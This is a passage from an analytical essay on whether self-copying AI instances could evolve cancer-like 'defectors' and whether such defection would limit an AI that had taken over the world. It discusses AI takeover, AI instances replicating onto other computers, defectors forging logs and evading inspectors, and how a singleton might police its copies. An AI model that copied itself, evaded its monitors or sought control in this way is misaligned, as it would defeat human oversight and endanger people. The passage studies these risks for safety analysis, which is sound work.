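Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, independently reached conclusions like Boudry's. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that evolution selects whole organisms, which must survive to reproduce, so all their abilities come to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers, he says, select weights, designs, training methods and data by how well the resulting system does its tasks, without counting the system's own survival.

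Drexler also doubts that there is always an individual for selection to act on. One AI product may use dozens of models, each started for a single task. In what he calls fleet learning, many instances pool their experience and all receive the same updated weights, so knowledge carries over from one version to the next without any individual persisting.

If the ten million instances learned only in this way, no instance would have successors of its own, and starting extra helpers would give an instance no lasting advantage. The argument is weaker for agents that keep their own notes, because an operator who copies a successful agent's files is selecting the whole agent, as a breeder selects a whole dog.

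Drexler doesn't think this makes AI safe. Language models learn from human writing to imitate people who want to survive and gain power, and they may act like those people when the context prompts it. He also warns that economic pressure on AI-run companies could produce lasting goals. But his main concern is that AI selected to please people will harm them, as social media algorithms did when companies optimised them for engagement. This resembles the invented payments more than a tumour, because the trait spreads by satisfying whoever does the selecting.

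Boudry uses Drexler's point to argue that a language model can't deceive anyone for its own benefit, because deceiving people successfully doesn't affect how widely it spreads. He grants that genes have interests without having intentions, because what they do affects their own future numbers. By that standard, an instance whose notes pass to every helper it starts also has an interest in spreading.

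### Can AI systems already copy themselves?

Müller and colleagues cite two preprints to argue that the danger is close. By their account, Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems could copy themselves without explicit prompting, and Air and colleagues found in 2026 that language models could break into computers through security flaws and copy themselves there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that self-copying makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

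Making a copy in a test is much easier than sustaining a population, because growth depends as much on how quickly defenders shut copies down as on the agent's skill. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts to copy itself, and defenders shut each copy down after one attempt. Each copy then leaves 0.5 successors on average, and the lineage dies out. If each copy gets three attempts before it is shut down, it leaves 1.5 successors on average, and the lineage can grow.

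Even a growing population doesn't evolve if its members have no inherited differences. Boudry and Friederich cite computer viruses, most of which multiply without mutating. Such a population could still do great damage, but it wouldn't get better at spreading.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that regulators should check for:

- The system can create new instances by itself.
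- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later instances.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting its code or further training.
- Something favours some variants over others, such as rewards, sales or evading detection.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

The self-copying tests mainly concern the first and last of these. A commenter under Boudry's essay argued that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already preserving and replicating themselves. Those agents shared lasting records and reached external computers, but METR didn't describe any of them copying itself.

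A system can have all five properties and still be harmless if its variants leave fewer than one successor each. Rana and Singh don't set a threshold for this, but they propose that developers record which prompts, memories and tools each version inherits. Developers could use these records to spot a defector long before it caused visible trouble. After 100 generations, the lineage with a 10 percent advantage in the earlier example has about 14,000 members, while in the standard models a lineage with no advantage that survives that long has about 50 on average. Developers couldn't tell from the records whether the larger lineage was harmful or just unusually good at its job.

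### Safer than a body in some ways, less safe in others

Defectors can take over only if instances differ, copies inherit the differences, the differences affect how many copies an instance leaves, and the defectors' lineages last long enough to spread. AI populations differ from bodies in ways that affect each condition.

| Difference from a body | Effect on the risk | Premise it affects |
|---|---|---|
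| Computers can copy files almost perfectly | Safer | Instances differ |
| Engineers can design defences, such as a fixed number of machines per job | Safer | Differences affect the number of copies |
| Operators can foresee some defectors and prepare for them | Safer | Lineages last long enough |
| Operators can restore the system from a backup | Safer | Lineages last long enough |
| Copies can inherit what an instance has learned | Less safe | Copies inherit differences |
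| Instances can exchange code and notes | Less safe | Instances differ, and copies inherit differences |
| Defectors can plan | Less safe | Instances differ, and lineages last long enough |
| Nobody has tested the defences over a long history | Less safe | Lineages last long enough |

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers freely borrow parts from one another, because lines of descent become mixed. The *PNAS* paper draws the opposite lesson. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes its argument that bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from other bacteria. An AI could likewise work out what it needs to spread, then find code that provides it.

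If every AI instance adopts whatever works for the others, a defector's descendants soon lose any advantage over their neighbours. But sharing can also help defectors, because a defector that finds a ready-made program for forging logs doesn't have to wait for one to evolve.

Foresight also helps both defectors and operators. Unlike a cell, an AI instance might read about a check it has never met and prepare for it. An operator can study the same information and change the check first. Boudry and Friederich are right that planning makes the process less Darwinian, but it can also make the process more dangerous if the defector is the one planning.

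The lack of a tested history is harder to make up for. Animals whose defences failed early in life left fewer offspring, so selection has tested mechanisms like p53 in enormous numbers of bodies. An AI's operators could plant harmless defectors in a sealed population and count how many the defences catch, but they could plant only the kinds they had thought of. Backups give some protection against other kinds, if someone notices the problem and has a backup from before the fault arose.

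### Which parts of the analogy carry over

Conclusions that depend only on how things multiply apply to both AI instances and cells. Starting out identical doesn't protect either population from defectors, but independent restraints and limits on inheritance help. These conclusions hold only if the premises in the table are true, which an operator can check.

How often cancer occurs depends on mutation rates, lifespans and habits, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI populations would fail.

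Cancer's persistence also does not show that defectors are inevitable, which is what the "thought cancer" conjecture claims. Natural selection barely favours defences against cancer in old age, but an AI that intends to keep running for a thousand years has reason to build defences that work for all that time, though they might still fail.

Tumour development is only a rough guide to how defectors might develop in AI populations. Most cancers die with their hosts, but an instance's notes could remain after it ends and reach another population. A tumour may also need decades to collect its mutations, while an instance that can edit its own notes might make the equivalent changes within hours.

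Cancer is the closest model when instances start other instances as helpers and pass their notes only to those helpers. Infection is a better model if habits spread mainly through messages, and animal breeding is a better model if an allocator copies the instances with the highest scores. A faulty update to the master copy is more like a mutation in a fertilised egg, because every cell in the body inherits such a mutation even though no cell has cheated.

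## Would internal defection limit an AI that had taken control of the world?

An AI that controlled the world would have no competitors to take advantage of its mistakes, but its own copies might still bring it down. Several writers have argued that every singleton would limit itself in this way. Their versions differ, but together they suggest an argument with five premises:

1. A singleton needs many subagents that act separately.
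2. These subagents must adapt to conditions that nobody foresaw.
3. As they adapt, they come to differ in ways that their successors inherit.
4. Some of the inherited differences help a subagent's lineage spread.
5. Policing can't hold such lineages back forever.

The conclusion is that the singleton breaks up unless it stays small enough to control. A subagent may be one instance or a settlement that runs millions of instances.

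### Disobedient subagents and warring factions

The 2010 LessWrong debate about adaptable subagents started from the trouble employers have with employees, which economists call the principal-agent problem. The commenter who raised it doubted that any singleton could escape it, because it occurs throughout human history and nature. Ants from different colonies usually fight, and the largest human organisations have more internal conflict than an ant colony, so cohesion seems to get harder as groups grow. An opponent answered that a singleton is like one colony, not a collection of them. The principal-agent argument explains why subagents might disobey, but a disobedient subagent is a defector only if it also multiplies.

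*God Hates Singletons*, a December 2023 essay in Palladium magazine, bases its argument more on politics than on copying. An AI that doesn't know whether conventional industry or self-replicating nanotechnology works better has to build both to compare them, and the two projects then compete for space and materials. Armies, intelligence agencies and industries compete in the same way within a state, even if they agree on ultimate values. Since a singleton has no outside enemy to unite its factions, they eventually fight, and war destroys any value that doesn't help a faction win.

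The comparison with human factions is weaker than it looks. The head of a government department gains pay and status from a bigger budget, but an instance that cares only about the original goal gains nothing from winning an argument for its data centre. Two such instances could still disagree about which plan would work, but both would want to find out. Their disagreement becomes dangerous if the data centres that take the most resources can also start the most new instances, so the political argument depends on the argument about copying. Palladium's argument about outside enemies is stronger. Competition between colonies helps to keep anarchist bees rare, and a singleton faces no equivalent competition.

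AI researchers had hoped to design agents that could read each other's programs and prove that they would cooperate. Palladium also argues that mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem seem to rule this out, because no consistent system can fully model its own consequences. But these theorems concern what a system can prove in general. For example, no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop, though it is easy to show that a particular simple program stops. In 2014, researchers including Yudkowsky used Löb's theorem, which the essay also cites, to design simple programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will too. An AI also doesn't need to understand itself to check that a copy's files match its own.

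In a 2026 LessWrong debate, one participant accepted that a single agency might come to control everything, but denied that this would end selection. The participant called such a power a "Lonelyton", to avoid suggesting that it would be eternal and unchanging. Earlier examples, which had dominated smaller worlds, included Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire. All of them had to keep innovating or stagnate and fall apart, after which selection resumed among the pieces.

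These empires are poor models for a singleton because they had outside rivals. Forethought notes, in discussing why past states were unstable, that Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered the Aztec Empire when it was about a century old. Empires also depended on people. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which couldn't happen if loyal AI systems did their jobs. But this assumes that the AI's instances would stay loyal, which proponents of the self-limiting argument dispute.

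### The weakest premises

On Earth, a singleton would need independent subagents less than people assumed in the 2010 debate. A radio signal can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second, so an instance can ask for instructions before it does anything important. But ten million instances would still have to work in parallel, and a central authority couldn't examine every decision in detail.

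A singleton could also get by with less adaptation than a company or an army. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology and hardly change. Such a civilisation would still have to survive natural disasters. Forethought cites an estimate that the natural risk to human civilisation is about one in 10,000 per century, or roughly one catastrophe per million years. An AI with nuclear power could survive years of darkness that would kill crops.

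Palladium objects that any successful set of values undermines itself by changing the world it was made for. Its example is liberty in America, which it considers a much less clear idea now than in the eighteenth century. A stagnant world would avoid most of this problem, but seizing control of a planet would change it enormously, so the objection is most serious in the years just after a takeover.

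The premise about inheritance is one of the two weakest. A singleton needs subagents that learn, and it needs new subagents, but it can make the new ones from a master copy rather than from those that have learned. If it does, and instances don't pass working notes to their successors, the changes an instance acquires by learning aren't inherited. The premise about spreading then fails too, because any extra helpers an instance gains are ordinary copies of the master. Both premises hold if the singleton lets its instances copy one another or share everything they learn.

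The other weak premise is that policing must eventually fail. Policing doesn't have to catch every defector, since a lineage dies out if its members leave fewer than one successor each on average. It might still break down at some point, and a small risk adds up over a long time. If the singleton has a constant 1 percent chance per century of losing control, it has even odds of losing it within about 6,900 years. But if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the chance that the singleton ever loses control is less than 2 percent.

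Forethought suggests that an institution could improve in roughly this way, by first becoming stable enough to last a few decades and then using that time to make itself safer. Assuming that the risk could keep halving is optimistic, because the inspectors might all share a blind spot that keeps the risk above some minimum. But even a permanent risk of one in a million per century would give the singleton a 50% chance of lasting 69 million years.

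The five premises also omit that copies could come into conflict without any inherited change. Forethought notes that exact copies of a human brain might do so because each would want its own happiness. An AI whose original goal was to keep itself running, or to increase its own reward, could have the same problem. Its ten million instances would have identical files, but each would want to keep itself running or increase its own reward. Such an AI would have good reason to run few copies or to give them a different goal.

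### Distance and delay

Policing gets harder when a singleton spreads to other stars. In the earlier example, a defector lineage took 169 generations to grow from a single instance to half the population, which is less than six months if the singleton replaces its instances daily. News from even the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, so the home system would learn of the takeover long after it was complete.

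A distant settlement would therefore need its own inspectors and its own master copy. These could work as well as the ones at home, but if they failed, help would be slow to arrive. Suppose the settlement is five light years from its nearest neighbour and ships travel at 1 percent of the speed of light. The neighbour would learn of the failure after five years, and its ships would take another 500 years to arrive, which would give the defectors time to prepare.

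The philosopher Torres has used the problem of distance to argue against colonising space at all. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres believes that nobody could create an interstellar "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for a power strong enough to keep order, and that the settlers would end up in a war of all against all. The argument is more convincing for settlers with different aims than for settlements that all run copies of one AI, because the copies might have nothing to fight over.

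Selection could still give them different aims at the frontier. Suppose each settlement takes 500 years to build its first ship, which then takes 500 years to reach the next star. One lineage skips some safety checks and builds its ships in 450 years. After 20 journeys it is one star ahead of the others, so it claims each new system first and its descendants make up a growing share of the frontier. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, used this kind of selection to predict how colonists would behave, including how long they would stay in one place and how fast their ships would fly.

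The effect requires colonists who differ and who compete. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that the behaviour of our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. If a singleton sends out identical colonists that all follow the same schedule, there are no differences for selection to act on. Rebels who leave later at the same speed can also never catch up with the first wave, although a defector that arises within that wave does not need to catch up.

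Hanson has also suggested that a civilisation might forbid expansion because it wants to stay unified. A singleton could "stay small" this way, but it would have to stop every unauthorised departure, since a single escaped colony could found a rival civilisation. The ban also wouldn't help people on Earth, who would still live under the AI.

Forethought doubts that expansion must divide a civilisation. A civilisation that wanted only to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring solar systems and stay in contact with them. If it spread much further, each colony could still preserve the same goal, and colonies that met again could resolve their differences by rules set before they left. If the colonies did divide, they might form several singletons. Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

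### Kowald's probes that wear out

Another argument concerns the machinery rather than the goal. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) tried to explain why no alien probe seems to have reached our solar system. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that lands on an asteroid or moon, mines it and builds copies of itself, which fly on to other stars. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, such probes could fill the galaxy within a few million years.

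Kowald proposed that the probes break down first. A machine that cuts metal slightly inaccurately builds a slightly worse cutting machine, which builds an even worse one. These errors can accumulate even if the probe's software remains perfect, so a hash of the files would not reveal them. Cells face a similar risk because ribosomes, which make proteins, are partly made of proteins themselves. If ribosomes fell below a certain accuracy, each generation would be worse than the last until the cell could make no proteins. Living cells normally stay above that accuracy, where the error rate settles at a stable level.

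Kowald illustrated the danger with a simple model. A probe's working condition after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the fraction of its condition that survives each round of copying. The time needed to build a new probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the condition at which copying stops and k sets the overall speed. In the example, each generation loses 5 percent of its condition (q = 0.95), copying stops at 10 percent, and the first round takes 500 years, which makes k equal to 425. By the twentieth generation, building a probe takes more than 1,600 years, and by the forty-fifth it is impossible.

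If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get further than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000. Without errors, they would reach 225 light years after 45,000 years and keep going.

The limit depends on the assumed loss per generation. If probes lost 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, they would last about 2,300 generations and travel about 11,500 light years. They might not wear out at all if they could correct their errors. For example, if each generation lost 5 percent of its condition but then repaired half of the difference between itself and the original design, the probes' condition would settle at about 95 percent.

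In reply to Kowald, Ellery (2025) argued in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that error-correcting codes would protect the probes' instructions, and that precise measurement and calibration would protect their manufacturing. For example, a probe could measure its parts against the wavelength of a particular kind of light, which is the same everywhere. Ellery also proposed limiting the number of generations, as telomeres do for cells. This would restrain mutants but also restrict expansion. With stars five light years apart, a limit of 1,000 generations would stop the probes 5,000 light years from home.

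Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that lasts indefinitely, but thinks they would never want to. Quality checks take time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer probes that copy themselves quickly and explore nearby stars. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that expects to exist for millions of years, because it would gain a great deal from durable probes. Kowald's model also has no defectors. All the probes in a generation are equally worn, so selection can't favor some over others, and the expansion stops because the machines fail.

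### Mutant probes that hunt other probes

Other researchers have studied probes that mutate and start to consume other probes for materials. This is much closer to selection for defectors, and it might also explain why we see no probes. Wiley (2011) argued in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that predators couldn't catch the original probes, because predators also have to stop and build copies. If the first probes spread outwards in a growing disk, a predator that arises later starts a smaller disk that never overtakes the first. However, predators that arose independently in enough places around the home system might surround the original probes and contain them.

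*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) simulated predators and prey on a network of stars. The numbers of both sometimes rose and fell in cycles and sometimes settled at fixed levels, but large numbers of prey could survive across the galaxy. Ellery likewise expects cycles, not extinction, with a period of

2π × √(τ_prey × τ_pred)

where the two values of τ (tau) are the characteristic replication times of prey and predators. If these were 500 and 2,000 years, a cycle would last about 6,300 years.

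A probe that recognised its relatives could avoid eating them. But Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that if one system controls both recognition and the search for materials, a single mutation may disrupt both. They expect new predators to keep arising, and suggest that the probes might evolve into many species much better than the originals. In both studies, mutants can defeat the probes' original purpose, but the galaxy remains full of self-copying machines.

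### Can a singleton control its own evolution?

In a 2004 essay on the future of human evolution, Bostrom argued that uncontrolled evolution could eliminate everything that people value. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of agent are fittest. He later listed taxation and the allocation of territory among the things a singleton can control, so it would have the means to carry out such a policy. If it took one machine in ten from any lineage that grew faster than its work required, a defector that would have left an average of 1.1 successors would leave 0.99. This works only if the singleton can recognise such lineages and the instances that collect the tax are loyal.

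Forethought explains how an institution might keep its subagents loyal. It could store its complicated goal in one or more minds and start fresh copies of them to rule on difficult cases. Inspectors would then only have to check that the other systems were trying to follow these rulings, which is easier than checking that each one understands the whole goal. A subagent that didn't know what to do could ask for a ruling. The copies might be misled by what they have to learn about a case, so the institution could tell several of them the same facts in different orders and see whether they reach the same verdict.

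If a piece of information kept causing disagreement, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect answer and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical research. A central interpreter would be a single point of failure, so Forethought suggests having several that settle their differences before anyone acts on their rulings. Across interstellar distances, the subagents would have to wait years for an answer or keep an interpreter of their own.

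Forethought also accepts that something like a computer virus could arise in an AI civilisation without anybody designing it, but thinks that regular resets would leave little variation for selection and that supervisors would notice a bug that copied itself. This now looks somewhat too confident, because experiments in 2026 showed planted ideas spreading among AI agents through messages and memory files. But the experiments also support part of Forethought's view, since a short warning made agents almost immune.

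To prevent rebellion, the institution could build far more loyal AI systems than there are humans or disloyal AIs, and assign one to watch each human and disloyal AI. This would work better against a human uprising than against defection, because it assumes an unlimited supply of AIs that stay loyal. Forethought considers it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it met no aliens, but says it can't rule out every source of drift.

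It also leaves open whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. An AI in control would have some of the same advantages. With no competitors, it could use slow, resource-intensive checks and refuse to build anything more capable than its inspectors. But humans would have failed to control this AI, and it might not know how its weights produce its goal. Without that understanding, it could copy its weights exactly but couldn't safely improve them.

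One participant in an online debate about AI successors thought that an AI designing its own successors would cause little selection. They argued that an AI that can design a better version of itself should also be good at checking that the new version shares its goal, and that it would probably make one successor, not many. Once it had solved the problem of checking a successor's goal, later versions would be easy to check, so selection would have only a handful of rounds to act. Over ten rounds, a variant with a 10 percent advantage per round grows only 2.6-fold relative to the others.

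An opponent replied that the problem might never become easy, because each new version would be harder to understand than the last. An AI that didn't insist on checking its successors could then improve faster than one that did. This matters in a race between several AIs, but a singleton can take as long as it likes over each version. It might still make a mistake, and every instance made from the faulty version would share the flaw even if selection didn't favor it.

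The reply applies only to new versions of the AI. If instances copy one another, the population can go through thousands of generations within a single version. To keep the number of generations to a handful, a singleton has to start every instance from a master copy and stop instances from passing on what they learn.

### Would humans benefit?

Defectors could arise within a singleton without weakening it, weaken it without causing it to collapse, or cause it to collapse without benefiting humans. People who expect a singleton to limit itself sometimes treat these four outcomes as one.

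Defectors will probably arise in any large population whose instances inherit one another's notes. But with regular inspections, a population of ten million might contain only about 20 defectors at a time, as in the earlier example, and the loss would hardly affect it.

Defectors weaken a singleton only if they take up a substantial share of its resources or damage something vital. Elephants and whales grow very large and live for decades even though some of them get cancer, and healthy people carry mutant clones throughout their tissues. Weakness also matters less to a singleton than to an animal or a company, because a singleton has no rivals to take advantage of it. Losing 30 percent of its output might bankrupt a company, but a singleton that lost 30 percent of its machines would still have the other 70 percent.

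The singleton would collapse only if defectors broke its central control. This could happen quickly if the AI were badly designed. In the earlier example, if instances copied one another and the system replaced them daily, the first lasting lineage of defectors took about 500 days to appear on average, and then less than six months to reach a majority. A more careful AI might last for millions of years. A collapse that late would not help anyone alive at the time of the takeover, and they might have no surviving descendants for it to help. An AI capable of taking over the world could also read the arguments that it would collapse, and prepare for it.

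Even an early collapse might not help, because the survivors would be whichever lineages spread best. Selection would favour those that seized electricity, land and factories, and it would give them no reason to spare the people who also needed these things. Instead of a singleton, Palladium expects AIs that live by "the law of the jungle", in a future that may be incompatible with natural humanity. Another writer who expects competition between AIs to continue guessed that a future controlled by such AIs would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stay in control, but thought it would be better than a universe run by one AI with an arbitrary goal.

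Humans would have the best chance if the singleton broke up while humans still controlled something its factions needed, such as power stations or chip factories. Rival factions might then bargain for human help, and lineages that treated people well might do better than the rest. If the AI had already automated everything it depended on, the factions would have little reason to bargain.
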